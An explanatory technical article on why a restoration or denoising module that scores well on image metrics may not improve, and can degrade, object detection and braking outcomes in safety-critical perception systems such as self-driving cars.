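# Evaluating denoising and restoration modules inside safety-critical perception systems

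## Perception pipelines and the place of restoration in them

A perception pipeline is the chain of steps that turns raw sensor data into a description of the surroundings that a planner or a person acts on. In a self-driving car, the description lists nearby road users with their positions and speeds, and the planner is the software that chooses the car's path. Rain, fog, snow, darkness, blur and sensor noise all make the raw data worse, an effect called degradation. One response is to add a restoration module, a pipeline step that tries to undo the degradation before the data reaches a later model, called the downstream model. Examples include rain removers, haze removers and denoisers, which remove random sensor noise.

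Systems other than cars use the same arrangement. *Obstacle Detection at Level Crossings under Adverse Weather Conditions* (Yan and Bengtsson, 2026) describes how image restorers and noise filters for laser scanners can clean an obstacle detector's input at railway level crossings. In *Rethinking Satellite Image Restoration for Onboard AI*, Dorise, Bellizzi and Hlimi (2026) designed a small network to correct blur and noise in images on board a satellite before they reach an object detector. In medical imaging, a denoiser can clean a low-dose computed tomography (CT) scan before a radiologist or a diagnostic model analyzes it.

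Most research on restoration has measured how close the restored image comes to a perfect one. Bibi and Kamal (2026) note in *UDA-Restoration* that earlier work mostly emphasizes image-quality scores and that the effect on driving perception remains under-researched. A module that improves the image can still fail to improve the perception system that uses it, or can make that system perform worse.

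### One frame, from the camera to the brake

Suppose a car is driving at 50 km/h (13.9 m/s) in rain while a pedestrian crosses the road ahead. Its camera takes 30 frames per second, and a rain-removal network processes the images before they reach a pedestrian detector. The car travels 46 cm between frames.

Light from the street passes through falling drops, the windscreen and the lens before it reaches the camera's sensor. The camera outputs a grid of about 6.2 million numbers per frame at 1920 by 1080 pixels, with three colour values for each pixel. The restoration module takes in this grid and outputs another of the same size, with the rain streaks reduced. Because the format stays the same, an engineer can add the module to an existing pipeline or remove it without rebuilding anything else.

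The detector reduces the restored image to a short list of boxes, each with four coordinates, a class label such as "pedestrian" and a confidence score. The software then discards boxes whose confidence falls below a chosen threshold. Kapse (2026), in *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures*, points out that a detector typically passes on only the box and the label, so later steps lose the context of the scene. If the pedestrian yields no box in this frame, no later step in this chain can return to the pixels to find her.

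The boxes then go to the tracker. In the reference implementation of Autoware, an open-source software stack for self-driving vehicles, the tracker matches detections across frames, gives each object an identity and estimates its velocity. It can also keep tracking an object when one detector misses it. A prediction step then uses each object's motion to estimate its likely paths.

The last two steps, planning and control, turn the description into movement. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) describes the classical design, in which the planner uses the predicted paths to produce a trajectory for the car, and the controller converts that trajectory into steering, throttle and brake commands. In this example, the trajectory ends short of the pedestrian and the command is to brake. Every step in the pipeline adds to the latency, which is the time from the capture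 of sensor data to the output computed from it.

Not every car splits driving into separate modules. Nebot and Berrio Perez report a shift towards end-to-end models, in which a single trained model maps raw sensor input directly to steering and acceleration; Tesla made the change in 2024. Modular designs remain in use. Autoware's *Architecture design* still lists perception, planning and control as separate components, and its version 2.0 adds AI planning next to the rule-based stack. A restoration module could also precede an end-to-end model, but the downstream model would then handle all of the driving, and there might be no intermediate bounding boxes to score.

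### What a restoration module tries to undo

The usual mathematical description of a degradation is

y = A(x) + e

Here x is the clean image the camera would have taken in good conditions, and y is the image it actually took. A is the degradation operator, which describes how blur, haze or snow alters the clean image, and e is noise. Restoration means estimating x from y.

Gao, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *From Physical Degradation Models to Task-Aware All-in-One Image Restoration*, set out the common forms for three kinds of weather. In the rain model, streaks simply add to the clean image. In the snow model, a mask marks the pixels that flakes cover, and there the flake replaces the scene. Haze mixes the scene with light scattered by the air:

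y = t·x + (1 − t)·L

where t is the share of the scene's light that gets through and L is the brightness of the lit air.

Some limits of restoration follow from this model. If t is 0.1, the contrast between a dark coat and the road behind it shrinks to a tenth. A haze remover with good estimates of t and L can subtract the second term and divide by t, which restores the contrast but also multiplies any sensor noise by ten. Under an opaque snowflake, nothing of x remains in y. Gao and colleagues call the task ill-posed because many different clean images are consistent with the same degraded one. When a snowflake hides part of a pedestrian, the restorer has to infer that part from neighbouring pixels, other frames or regularities in its training images.

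Different kinds of module address different parts of the equation. A denoiser reduces e. The simplest denoisers average similar pixels, so that independent errors cancel, but this loses some fine detail. A rain remover has to separate streaks from thin, bright objects in the scene, such as railings, and video methods can also use the background's consistent motion between frames. Haze removers estimate t and L. One well-known method that Yan and Bengtsson describe relies on most small patches of a haze-free outdoor photograph having at least one dark colour channel, so that brightness in the darkest channel indicates haze. The method makes errors on pale surfaces, which are bright in every channel even without haze.

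Snow filters for LiDAR work on point clouds, which are sets of 3D positions measured from the time laser pulses take to return. Snowflakes reflect some pulses early, creating false points in the air. *Survey on LiDAR Perception in Adverse Weather Conditions* (Dreissig, Scheuble and colleagues, 2023) reviews filters that delete these points. Radius outlier removal deletes any point with too few neighbours nearby. It can also delete points on distant objects, which are sparse too, so a later version adjusts its threshold with distance. Low-intensity outlier removal instead uses the weak reflection from snow. Dark objects can also reflect weakly, so this filter needs a second check on point density.

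Denoising and restoration modules can make different errors. A filter that only deletes points can erase a pedestrian but cannot add a false one, whereas an image restorer rewrites every pixel and can do either.

### Training on pairs

Most learned restorers are trained on pairs of images, one clean and one degraded. The network estimates the clean image from the degraded one, a loss function measures the distance between the estimate and the clean original, and training adjusts the network's parameters to reduce that distance across all the pairs. Gao and colleagues trained their rain remover on 13,712 such pairs.

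Real pairs of clean and degraded images are hard to obtain. Nobody can photograph a busy street in the rain and then again when it is dry with every pedestrian in the same place. Even for plain denoising, according to *Reconstruction-Aware Distribution Matching for Inverse Problems with Unpaired Data* (2026), researchers typically build the clean reference from several exposures of one scene, which can introduce brightness changes and subpixel misalignments. The common solution is to degrade clean images artificially with a chosen A and e. Dorise and colleagues did this with a simulator of satellite optics that blurs each image, samples it more coarsely and adds noise that grows with brightness. Other methods use unpaired data and need only a collection of clean images and an unmatched collection of degraded ones.

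A network trained on simulated pairs learns to remove the simulator's rain, but real rain also leaves drops on the lens that blur parts of the picture. Its loss function usually contains no term for pedestrian detection. The one that Dorise and colleagues used adds up differences in pixels, in the features of another pretrained network, and in spatial frequencies.

### Scoring an image and scoring a detector

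The two standard scores for restored images both need a clean reference. PSNR, the peak signal-to-noise ratio, measures pixel error:

PSNR = 10 · log₁₀(MAX² / MSE)

MAX is the largest value a pixel can take (255 in an 8-bit image) and MSE is the mean squared difference between the restored and the clean image over all pixels. The result is in decibels (dB), and higher is better. Dorise and colleagues report 27.5 dB for their network against 20.6 dB for a traditional restoration pipeline on the same simulated images. This 6.9 dB gain corresponds to reducing the mean squared error to about a fifth. SSIM, the structural similarity index, compares the two images window by window on brightness, contrast and pattern, then averages the results. Identical images score 1.

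PSNR averages error over the whole frame, so small objects barely affect it. Suppose the pedestrian in the example occupies 20 by 50 pixels, about one two-thousandth of the image. If a restorer with a PSNR of 32 dB erased her completely, at an error of 50 grey levels per pixel, its score would fall by roughly 0.12 dB. By contrast, the two best rain removers in the main comparison by Gao and colleagues differ by 0.74 dB.

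Detectors have their own score, average precision (AP). A detection counts as correct if its box overlaps enough with the box of a labelled object of the same class. The overlap is commonly considered enough when the area the boxes share is at least half of the total area they cover. Precision is the share of detections that are correct, and recall is the share of labelled objects found. Lowering the confidence threshold finds more objects but usually adds false detections. Varying the threshold traces a curve of precision against recall, and AP is the area under that curve. Mean average precision (mAP) is the mean of AP over object classes.

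Image degradation can reduce precision and recall by very different amounts. Dorise and colleagues trained and tested a detector on clean aerial images and reached a precision of 86.6% and a recall of 69.3%. When they trained and tested the same detector design on heavily degraded copies, precision fell by almost 23 percentage points and recall by less than 9. The difference matters for a car because a false detection may cause needless braking, while a missed object may cause a collision. A car's detector also runs at a single confidence threshold, whereas average precision (AP) summarizes performance across all thresholds.

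### Levels of test

A component-level test compares one module's output with a reference for that module. For example, PSNR on restored frames tests the rain remover, and AP on the detector's own test images tests the detector. A system-level test checks what the whole system does, such as whether the car brakes in time. Computing the detector's AP on restored frames falls between the two, because it tests the rain remover and detector together but leaves out the tracker, the planner and the brakes.

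Tests also differ in whether the pipeline's outputs affect its later inputs. In an open-loop test the pipeline runs on recorded data, so if the detector misses the pedestrian for three frames, the rest of the recording stays the same. In a closed-loop test the outputs control the car and so change what the camera captures next. If braking has to wait for the detection, the same three missed frames delay it by a tenth of a second, in which the car travels 1.4 m without slowing. Every later frame then shows the pedestrian from closer up.

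Closed loops are hard to analyse mathematically because no simple formula describes how a perception system turns a scene into outputs. *Control Analysis and Design for Autonomous Vehicles Subject to Imperfect AI-Based Perception* (2025) avoids this problem by modelling only the errors, as missed detections and measurement noise added to the true state of the world. The analysis is only as accurate as its error statistics, which a new restoration module can change.

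### Robustness as a claim with three parts

"Robust" is the word that people most often use for a perception system that copes with bad conditions, and on its own it is close to empty. Freiesleben and Grote (2023), in *Beyond generalization*, define it as a relation. Some target quantity T is robust to changes in a modifier M, over a stated domain D of changes and with a tolerance α, if

d(T, Tₘ) ≤ α for every m in D

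where Tₘ is the value of the target once M has been set to m, and d measures the difference. In practical terms a claim of robustness has to name the disturbance (the modifier together with its domain), the measured outcome, and how much loss is tolerable. Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Vagueness*, put the first two as "robustness to what" and "robustness of what"; in medicine, their examples of the disturbance include a different scanner model or radiation dose in CT. The tolerance depends on the use. Freiesleben and Grote would allow a model that supports clinical decisions much less of it than a filter for emails from fraudulent academic publishers.

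Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of robustness but, as Tamponi and colleagues observe, it gives no metrics or acceptability thresholds.

The sentences "the denoiser is robust" and "the car is robust" might read as follows when written out in full, with the rain-removal network in place of the denoiser and thresholds invented for illustration.

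| Part of the claim | "The denoiser is robust" | "The car is robust" |
|---|---|---|
| Disturbance | Simulated rain streaks, from light to heavy | Real rain up to a stated rate, with spray, a wet road and drops on the windscreen |
| Measured outcome | PSNR against the clean original | Whether the car stops before it reaches the pedestrian |
| Tolerated loss | 1 dB between light and heavy rain | A stated, very small rise in the collision rate over dry weather |

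The two claims differ in every row, and neither implies the other. The network could stay within its 1 dB on every simulated frame, yet on the road the pedestrian could be hidden by drops on the windscreen, which the simulator doesn't model. The network could also miss its PSNR threshold and the car could still stop in time, because the tracker kept estimating the pedestrian's position through the bad frames.

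## Why a robust component does not guarantee a robust system

The simulator in the last example leaves out drops on the windscreen. Even if its rain matched real rain exactly, good results for the module might not carry over to the car. A restorer can discard information that the detector needs, or improve parts of the image that hardly affect detection. Later modules may depend on mistakes that the restorer used to make. A guarantee proved for the detector may also not cover the images that the restorer produces.

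### Restoration cannot add information

Write c for the fact that matters, such as whether a patch of the image contains a pedestrian, y for the degraded image and r for the restored one. The restorer computes r from y alone, so r can depend on c only through y. Information theory measures how much one quantity reveals about another by their mutual information:

I(c; y) = H(c) − H(c | y)

H(c) is the uncertainty about c before anyone looks at the image, and H(c | y) is the average uncertainty that remains afterwards. A yes-or-no question with even odds has an uncertainty of one bit. The data-processing inequality then holds for every possible restorer:

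I(c; r) ≤ I(c; y)

Turgeman and Tirer (2025), in *Does the Data Processing Inequality Reflect Practice?*, prove the matching result for errors in a two-class problem: the best possible classifier does at least as well on the original data as on any processed version. For example, running a restorer and then applying a rule for finding pedestrians is itself a rule for raw images, so the best rule for raw images must be at least as good. Training the restorer doesn't change this, because a trained network is a fixed function and an ideal detector would already incorporate whatever the network learned about clean streets in general.

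A restorer can remove information that the detector needs. Suppose that half of all patches with a faint dark vertical line contain a distant pedestrian and the other half contain a rain streak. Small differences at the edges of the line let an ideal detector classify 90% of each kind correctly, so the raw patch carries 0.53 bits of information about whether a pedestrian is present. If a restorer replaces both kinds of line with clean road, the patches become identical, the information falls to zero, and the detector can only guess. A restorer loses no information if its input can be recovered from its output, as with a brightness change that clips no values.

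### Denoising and the detection of a faint spot

Li, Zhou and colleagues looked for this loss in trained networks in *Assessing the Impact of Deep Neural Network-based Image Denoising* (2021). They simulated nuclear-medicine images of 64 by 64 pixels with random lumpy backgrounds and heavy noise. Half of the images contained a faint, blurred spot of known shape at the centre, and the task was to decide whether the spot was there. They trained denoisers with 3 to 13 layers on 20,000 pairs of noisy and noise-free images and tested them on another 20,000 noisy images. One family of denoisers minimized squared pixel error, and the other minimized differences in the features that a separate pretrained network extracts.

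In this field, an "observer" is any person or procedure that makes the decision. Li and colleagues used five mathematical observers. The first was a large neural network that approximated the ideal observer. The second was the Hotelling observer, the best rule that only adds up weighted pixel values, which accounts for how pixels vary together. The third and fourth were versions of the Hotelling observer, one that was more numerically stable and one that imitated human readers. The fifth matched the image against a template of the spot. The study scored observers by AUC, the chance that an observer rates a random image with the spot above a random image without it. AUC is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect detection.

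Deeper denoisers scored better on the usual image metrics. For the family trained on pixel error, root-mean-square error fell from 75.4 in the noisy images to 13.1 after a three-layer denoiser and 11.5 after a thirteen-layer one, while SSIM rose from 0.37 to 0.94 and then 0.95. But all five observers were better at detection on the noisy images than on the denoised ones. The near-ideal network and the first two Hotelling observers lost more performance as the denoiser grew deeper, while depth made little difference to the human-like observer or the template.

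In a smaller experiment, Li and colleagues used purely linear denoisers, which let them track the stabilized Hotelling observer's performance from layer to layer and find where it fell. Its AUC was 0.638 on the noisy images, 0.628 after a nine-layer denoiser and 0.616 after a fifteen-layer one. Each figure has a standard error of 0.003, so the drop at fifteen layers is small but clear. Inside the fifteen-layer network, the AUC stayed at 0.638 until the last layer, which irreversibly merges 32 feature maps into a single image.

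Detection declined most for small spots and showed no significant decline for the broadest one. Li and colleagues attribute this to the loss function, which weights every pixel equally, so that a small spot has little influence on training. A distant pedestrian who fills one two-thousandth of the frame would also have little influence. Still, finding her is much harder than checking one known place for one known shape, and the decline in a street scene could be larger or smaller.

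Denoising helped in one setting, where a shallow observer network performed better on the output of a three-layer denoiser than on the noisy images. The benefit disappeared when either network was deeper.

### Why a limited detector can still gain

The data-processing inequality concerns all the information in an image, including patterns that no practical detector could extract. Lu, Sengupta and colleagues (2025), in *Observer-usable Information as a Task-specific Image Quality Metric*, apply a measure that leaves those patterns out. Let V be the set of all prediction rules that a given type of detector can carry out. The usable information, or V-information, is

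I_V(y → c) = H(c) − min over v in V of E[−log v(c | y)]

where v(c | y) is the probability that rule v assigns to the true answer, and E is the average over images. The second term is the familiar cross-entropy loss of the best detector in the set. If V contains every possible rule, the measure equals mutual information and no processing can raise it. With a restricted V, processing can raise it, because a restorer may do a step of the work that the detector cannot do for itself.

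Lu and colleagues tested this on brain scans from 1,113 adults. They inserted small artificial lesions, then imitated a cheap low-field scanner by removing fine detail and adding noise. At the lower of two noise levels, a restoration network raised PSNR from 15.7 to 30.0 dB and SSIM from 0.43 to 0.89. In one of the settings at this noise level, observer networks with fewer than four modules detected lesions better in the restored scans, while larger ones did better on the unrestored scans. The reversal appeared in both AUC and V-information. The AUC result is stronger evidence because it was measured on separate test images, whereas V-information was measured on the training images, which larger networks fit more closely anyway. In a harder task, distinguishing scans with zero, one or two lesions, observers of every size still did better on restored scans, although the gap narrowed.

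Shortage of training data is another limit. Turgeman and Tirer study two classes of data points, each scattered around its own centre in d dimensions. Their classifier estimates the two centres from N labelled examples per class and assigns a new point to the nearer one. With unlimited examples it becomes the ideal classifier. They then add a processing step that keeps the direction separating the centres and cuts the number of dimensions from d to k. Without processing, the error rate is approximately

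Q( √S / √(1 + (d/(2S) + 1)/N + d/(4S·N²)) )

Here S is the squared ratio of half the distance between the centres to the noise, and Q(a) is the chance that a standard normal variable exceeds a. With processing, k replaces d, which always lowers the error. The table gives the formula's values for d = 2,000, k = 1,000 and S = 2.25.

| Labelled examples per class | Error on raw data | Error on processed data |
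|---|---|---|
| 100 | 26.1% | 20.2% |
| 1,000 | 10.6% | 8.8% |
| 100,000 | 6.7% | 6.7% |

The gain exists for any finite training set, but it shrinks towards zero as the training set grows. This kind of processing is also a favourable case, because it preserves the difference between the classes by construction. A restorer trained on pixel error is not guaranteed to do so. Even so, when Turgeman and Tirer put an ordinary denoising network in front of an image classifier on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, it reduced classification errors across the range of training-set sizes. The benefit first rose and then fell as the training set grew.

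In those experiments, the classifier was trained and used on equally noisy images. A detector trained only in dry weather is at a further disadvantage in rain, and a restorer that makes wet images look more like dry ones should help it. That is probably the main argument for the rain remover in the example, but it weakens once the detector has trained on plenty of rainy images.

### Better by the wrong measure

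A restorer can also improve by its own score and still make a detector worse, even after the detector is retrained. Wu, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *Fixes That Fail*, call this a self-defeating improvement. In their definition, a new upstream model v′ with a lower test loss on its own task replaces v, and the downstream model w is retrained on the new outputs to give w′. The improvement is self-defeating if w′ has a higher test loss than w had with v. Retraining rules out the explanation that the detector hadn't adjusted to its new input.

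Their analysis splits the detector's excess loss into three parts. Let L(w∘v) be the expected detection loss of the pipeline that runs v and then w. Let w* be the best possible detector with access to the original input, w† the best possible detector that works from v's output, and w‡ the best detector of the chosen design that works from v's output. Then

L(w∘v) − L(w*) = [L(w†∘v) − L(w*)] + [L(w‡∘v) − L(w†∘v)] + [L(w∘v) − L(w‡∘v)]

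The first bracket is the upstream error, the loss that remains even with a perfect detector behind v. It grows when v's training objective does not match what the detector needs. Wu and colleagues give the example of an image model that, as it gets better at separating cats from dogs, makes all dogs look alike to a later model that must distinguish breeds.

The second bracketed term is the approximation error, which comes from the detector's design. In one of the paper's illustrations, the improved upstream outputs are closer to the truth, but the boundary between the two classes is more curved, so a downstream model that can only draw straight boundaries does worse.

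The last bracketed term is the estimation error, which arises when the chosen design includes a good detector but training doesn't find it, because there are too few examples or the optimizer isn't good enough. In the paper's illustration, the downstream model has just six training examples. After the upstream improvement, the best decision boundary is more complex, and six examples are no longer enough to determine it.

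If the restored image is the detector's only input, the data-processing argument implies that the upstream error in the decomposition cannot be negative, and without the restorer it is zero. A restorer therefore lowers the total loss only if it reduces the approximation and estimation errors by more than the upstream error it introduces.

### The stereo-vision study

Wu and colleagues then produced self-defeating improvements in a system of the kind a self-driving car might use. Its upstream model estimates depth, but the position in the pipeline is the same as a restorer's. The system starts from two cameras mounted side by side. A point in the scene appears at slightly different horizontal positions in the two pictures, and this shift, the disparity, gives its depth:

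depth = C / disparity

where C is a constant of the camera pair. A network estimates the disparity of every pixel, a fixed formula turns the result into a 3D point cloud, and separate detectors search the cloud and the images for cars and pedestrians.

Wu and colleagues trained the disparity network in two ways on KITTI, a standard set of driving recordings. The old version minimized the average error in depth, and the new one the average error in disparity. The module was tested on disparity, so the new version had the lower error, at 1.21 against 1.28. They trained two detector designs, Point-RCNN and Frustum PointNet, on the output of each version.

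| Detector | 3D AP with old disparity model | 3D AP with new disparity model |
|---|---|---|
| Cars, Point-RCNN | 39.91 | 38.75 |
| Cars, Frustum PointNet | 33.64 | 32.78 |
| Pedestrians, Point-RCNN | 34.42 | 27.64 |
| Pedestrians, Frustum PointNet | 43.02 | 43.10 |
| Pedestrians, Point-RCNN, trained only on those within 20 m | 30.53 | 34.20 |
| Pedestrians, Frustum PointNet, trained only on those within 20 m | 44.10 | 46.14 |

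Car detection got worse with both designs. The cause is the depth formula, in which depth equals a constant C divided by disparity. With an assumed C of 400, disparity in pixels and depth in metres, a point 10 m away has a disparity of 40 pixels, and an estimate one pixel too low puts it 26 cm too far away. At 40 m the disparity is 10 pixels, and the same mistake adds 4.4 m. Training on depth error therefore penalizes mistakes at long range heavily, while training on disparity error treats a one-pixel mistake the same at any distance. The new network's disparity error fell from 1.32 to 1.21 within 20 m and rose from about 1.1 to 1.2 beyond that. The overall score improved because nearby points dominate the average, but most of the cars were relatively far away. Wu and colleagues conclude that the upstream error probably increased.

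Although the upgrade improved disparity accuracy in the wrong places for detection, more accurate disparity is still worth having. The Point-RCNN car detector reached an AP of 68.06 with the true disparities as input.

The pedestrian results are stranger, because the test counted only pedestrians within 20 m, where the new disparity model was better. Point-RCNN still lost almost seven points. Frustum PointNet was level in 3D AP but lost about two points when scored on a bird's-eye view. Wu and colleagues suspected the training data, which included pedestrians at every distance. The new model made the distant ones noisier, which could make it harder for the detectors to learn the shape of a pedestrian. When they removed pedestrians beyond 20 m from the training set, the new disparity model beat the old one for both detectors and on both ways of scoring. The upstream outputs had become better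 for this task, so the problem was in the approximation or estimation error.

Dropping distant pedestrians is a limited fix. It hurt Point-RCNN with the old disparity model, so the best result with the new model (34.20) is no better than the best with the old one (34.42). A car at 50 km/h needs more than 20 m of warning on a wet road, so its detector can't ignore distant pedestrians. The study covers only one dataset and one upgrade, with no error bars on the AP figures. The one-point drops for cars are convincing more because they appear in both designs and under both scoring methods than because of their size.

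For the rain remover, PSNR has the same weakness as average disparity error, since it too averages over the whole frame.

### Errors that used to cancel

Most driving systems combine several upstream models, and the best version of one depends on the others. Wu and colleagues call the loss from a mismatch between them the upstream compatibility error. Suppose two modules estimate the distance to a pedestrian. In each frame, one overestimates by a random amount, typically 2 m, and the other underestimates by the same amount, so their average is exactly right. An engineer then replaces the first module with one whose typical error is half as large, 1 m, and independent of the second module's. Retraining can reweight the two estimates, but even with the best weights, 0.8 for the new module and 0.2 for the old one, the combined estimate is typically wrong by 0.9 m.

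Wu and colleagues admit that their illustrations of perfect cancellation are contrived, but the underlying dependence is common. It is called entanglement, and *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (Sculley, Holt and colleagues, 2015) summarizes it as "Changing Anything Changes Everything". The paper describes a model that has adapted to a slightly miscalibrated input signal and gets worse when someone silently corrects that signal.

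*On Human Intellect and Machine Failures* (Nushi, Kamar and colleagues, 2016) measured how correcting one component affected the output of a working photo-captioning system. One component lists words for what is in the picture, a language model builds candidate sentences from those words without access to the picture, and a third component picks the best sentence. The researchers paid people to correct the output of one component at a time, then ran the rest of the system unchanged. On 1,000 images, 57.8% of the original captions were satisfactory. Correcting the objects in the word list raised this to 69.1%. Correcting the activities lowered it to 57.1%, because the language model often could not form a sensible sentence from the right verbs. In one case, the corrected list described a teddy bear wearing glasses, but the language model rated that as unlikely and produced a caption about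 a person.

The drop from 57.8% to 57.1% is only seven images and could be chance. The more notable result is that perfect activity words brought no visible benefit. Nushi and colleagues also left the later components unchanged, so this is weaker evidence than the stereo study, where the detectors could adapt.

Upgrading a module can harm the system even if the module's average score stays the same. In *An Empirical Analysis of Backward Compatibility in Machine Learning Systems*, Srivastava, Nushi and colleagues (2020) trained a simple credit-risk model twice on the same data with different random seeds. Both models had an average accuracy of 70.5%, but the second got 5.5% of the first model's correct cases wrong, and about 22% of the second model's mistakes were new. Later components may have learned to suppress the old mistakes but not the new ones. Similarly, a rain remover retrained to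 the same PSNR could leave different streaks, in places where the detector has never encountered them.

### Sensitivity along a chain

Some researchers try to prove robustness instead of measuring it, by bounding how strongly a module's output can react to its input. A function f has Lipschitz constant K if

‖f(a) − f(b)‖ ≤ K · ‖a − b‖

for all inputs a and b, where ‖ ‖ measures the size of a difference. K is a worst-case sensitivity. If the restorer v has constant K_v and the detector w has constant K_w, then applying the definition twice gives

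‖w(v(a)) − w(v(b))‖ ≤ K_w · ‖v(a) − v(b)‖ ≤ K_w · K_v · ‖a − b‖

so the product of the two constants bounds the chain, as *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (2026) sets out for functions in general.

The haze remover from the previous section divides by the transmitted share of light t, so with t fixed at 0.1 its constant is 10. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the detector's confidence can change by at most 0.02 for each grey level by which any or all pixels change. It reports the pedestrian with a confidence of 0.70, and the threshold is 0.50. On its own, the detector is guaranteed to keep detecting her under any disturbance of up to 10 grey levels per pixel. Behind the haze remover, the bound becomes 0.2 per grey level, so the guarantee covers disturbances of only 1 grey level in the camera's image. Sensor noise of 2 grey levels exceeds that. The haze remover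 may still be worth having, since without it the detector might never reach a confidence of 0.70.

A large product does not prove that the chain is fragile. *Almost-Orthogonal Layers for Efficient General-Purpose Lipschitz Networks* (2022) points out that, for the layers inside a network, the product can grossly overestimate the true sensitivity, because the change that one layer amplifies most is rarely the change to which the next layer reacts most. The same holds between modules. If the haze remover mainly amplifies fine grain and the detector mostly ignores fine grain, the real effect is small, so the detections may be fine even though the guarantee is lost.

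Choosing a gentler restorer has its own cost. Ohayon, Michaeli and Elad (2023), in *The Perception-Robustness Tradeoff in Deterministic Image Restoration*, prove that realistic output forces high sensitivity. Their theorem covers restorers that always give the same output for the same input, and degradations that cannot be undone perfectly. It states that

K ≥ m₁ / √W − m₂

where m₁ and m₂ are positive constants and W measures how far pairs of restored and degraded images differ, statistically, from pairs of clean and degraded images. W is small when the restored images look natural and fit the input they came from. As W approaches zero, K grows without limit.

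An example from Ohayon and colleagues shows why a restorer with more realistic outputs can be less robust. Let the clean signal x be a random number with variance 1, and let y be x plus noise that also has variance 1. The restorer with the least squared error returns y/2. Its Lipschitz constant is 0.5, so it halves any change in its input. But its outputs have variance 0.5 instead of 1, which is the counterpart of a blurry picture. For any given y, the true x is still scattered around y/2. A restorer that returns one value for each y can imitate this scatter only if its output jumps between almost identical inputs. In tests on networks that enlarge small images, Ohayon and colleagues found that, as predicted, average robustness to small, deliberately chosen input changes got worse as the outputs matched natural images more closely.

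Many guarantees hold only for a stated set of inputs. *Analytical bounds on the local Lipschitz constants of ReLU networks* (2021) covers sensitivity bounds of this kind. The product rule still applies to them, provided that the restorer's outputs fall inside the set for which the detector's bound holds. Ordinary restoration scores cannot confirm this. Suppose the detector's guarantee covers images within 10 grey levels of a clean image at every pixel. A restorer with a PSNR of 32 dB has a root-mean-square error of 6.4 grey levels, but its error at individual pixels can be much larger than 10. The restorer that erased the pedestrian in the earlier example had almost the same PSNR, but its error was 50 grey levels at each pixel of the pedestrian, so the guarantee does not cover its output.

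Engineers can make this condition explicit with a contract, which states what a module assumes about its input and what it guarantees about its output if the assumption holds. Two modules fit together when the guarantee of the first implies the assumption of the second. *Pacti* (2023) presents a software tool for this kind of reasoning and uses a vehicle's safety contract and its controller's contract to derive the detection rates that the object detector must reach. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) uses perception contracts, which bound a perception module's possible outputs over part of the environment. The bounds are loose enough to contain the module's real behaviour but tight enough to prove, for instance, that a car stays in its lane. However, *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?* (2025), a survey of guarantees for computer-controlled physical systems, found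 few explicit assumptions about perception behind the safety guarantees it reviewed.

### When a weak component does no harm

A system can also be robust when its restoration module is not. The detector may have been trained on enough rainy images to detect objects despite the streaks that a poor restorer leaves behind. Or, as in the earlier example, the tracker may keep track of the car through the bad frames.

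Whether a system can tolerate a perception component's failures depends more on their pattern than on their number. *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?* describes a safety proof that tolerates missing measurements as long as no window of m consecutive measurements lacks more than k of them. With m = 10 and k = 3, a detector that misses every fourth frame meets this condition, because ten consecutive frames never contain more than three misses. A detector that misses four frames in a row once in every hundred violates it, even though it fails only 4% of the time rather than 25% and so has much higher recall.

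A second sensor can also detect what the first misses. If the camera channel and the LiDAR channel each miss the pedestrian in 10% of frames, and their misses are independent, both miss her in only 1%. This benefit depends on the independence. Sculley and colleagues warn that improving one component can make the whole system worse if its remaining errors overlap more with those of the other components. Suppose a new rain remover cuts the camera's misses from 10% to 8% of frames, but all of them now occur in heavy spray that also blinds the LiDAR. Both channels then miss the pedestrian in 8% of frames, eight times as often as before the upgrade. Bad weather tends to degrade several sensors at once, so an estimate of redundancy made in dry conditions can be far too optimistic in the rain.

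## Deriving the module's requirement from the hazard

How many frames a car can go without detecting a pedestrian and still stop in time depends on how far away the pedestrian is and how hard the car can brake. An engineer can start from the collision and calculate backwards to the last frame in which a detection would still prevent it. The rain remover and the detector must together produce a detection by that frame.

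### From the collision back to the camera

The car in the example travels at 13.9 m/s. Suppose it brakes at 6 m/s². Its braking distance is then

v² / (2a) = 13.9² / (2 · 6) ≈ 16 m

Suppose also that half a second passes between the capture of the deciding frame and the moment the brakes take hold, which covers the computation in every module and the build-up of brake pressure. The car travels another 7 m in that time, so it must capture the deciding frame at least 23 m from the pedestrian.

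If she steps out from behind a parked van 40 m ahead, 17 m remain. The car covers them in 1.2 s, during which the camera takes 36 frames. Restoration time is part of the half-second delay, so every 33 ms that a slower network adds leaves one fewer frame.

All these figures are assumptions, and the braking figure is optimistic. *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar calculation for a car approaching a stop sign, using friction coefficients of 0.7 to 0.8 for dry asphalt and 0.1 to 0.6 for wet or icy asphalt. Braking at 6 m/s² needs a coefficient of about 0.61, so the example assumes good tyres and a good road. The table shows how the number of available frames falls on worse surfaces if the speed, the delay and the 40 m sighting distance stay the same.

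| Friction coefficient | Deceleration | Stopping distance, with delay | Frames left to confirm the pedestrian |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.61 | 6 m/s² | 23 m | 36 |
| 0.51 | 5 m/s² | 26 m | 29 |
| 0.41 | 4 m/s² | 31 m | 19 |
| 0.25 | 2.5 m/s² | 46 m | none |

Vassilev and colleagues use 0.25 in their wet-road example. At that value the car needs more distance to stop than it has, so no restoration module can prevent the collision and the only remedy is to drive more slowly.

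### Detections where they count

By this calculation, the pipeline has to find the pedestrian and confirm that she is real while she is between 40 m and 23 m away. *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* (Burton, 2022) gives a criterion of this form for a pedestrian detector. The detector must correctly detect each pedestrian within a critical range in any sequence of N images, with a detection rate and a position error good enough to avoid collisions. The engineer has to set the range, N, the rate and the error for the particular car.

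AP does not use these numbers. It normally pools pedestrians at all distances, so detecting the pedestrian in the example at 20 m counts as a success, even though the brakes would then take hold 13 m from her and the car would hit her at about 22 km/h.

AP also doesn't measure how misses are distributed across frames and people. Suppose the car meets a hundred pedestrians, one after another, and the detector misses them in 10% of the frames in the band. If the misses are spread evenly, each pedestrian loses three or four frames out of 36, and the tracker can bridge the gaps. If the misses all fall on the same ten people, perhaps those in dark coats, the car doesn't detect them until it is too late to stop. Recall is 90% in both cases, and AP can be identical.

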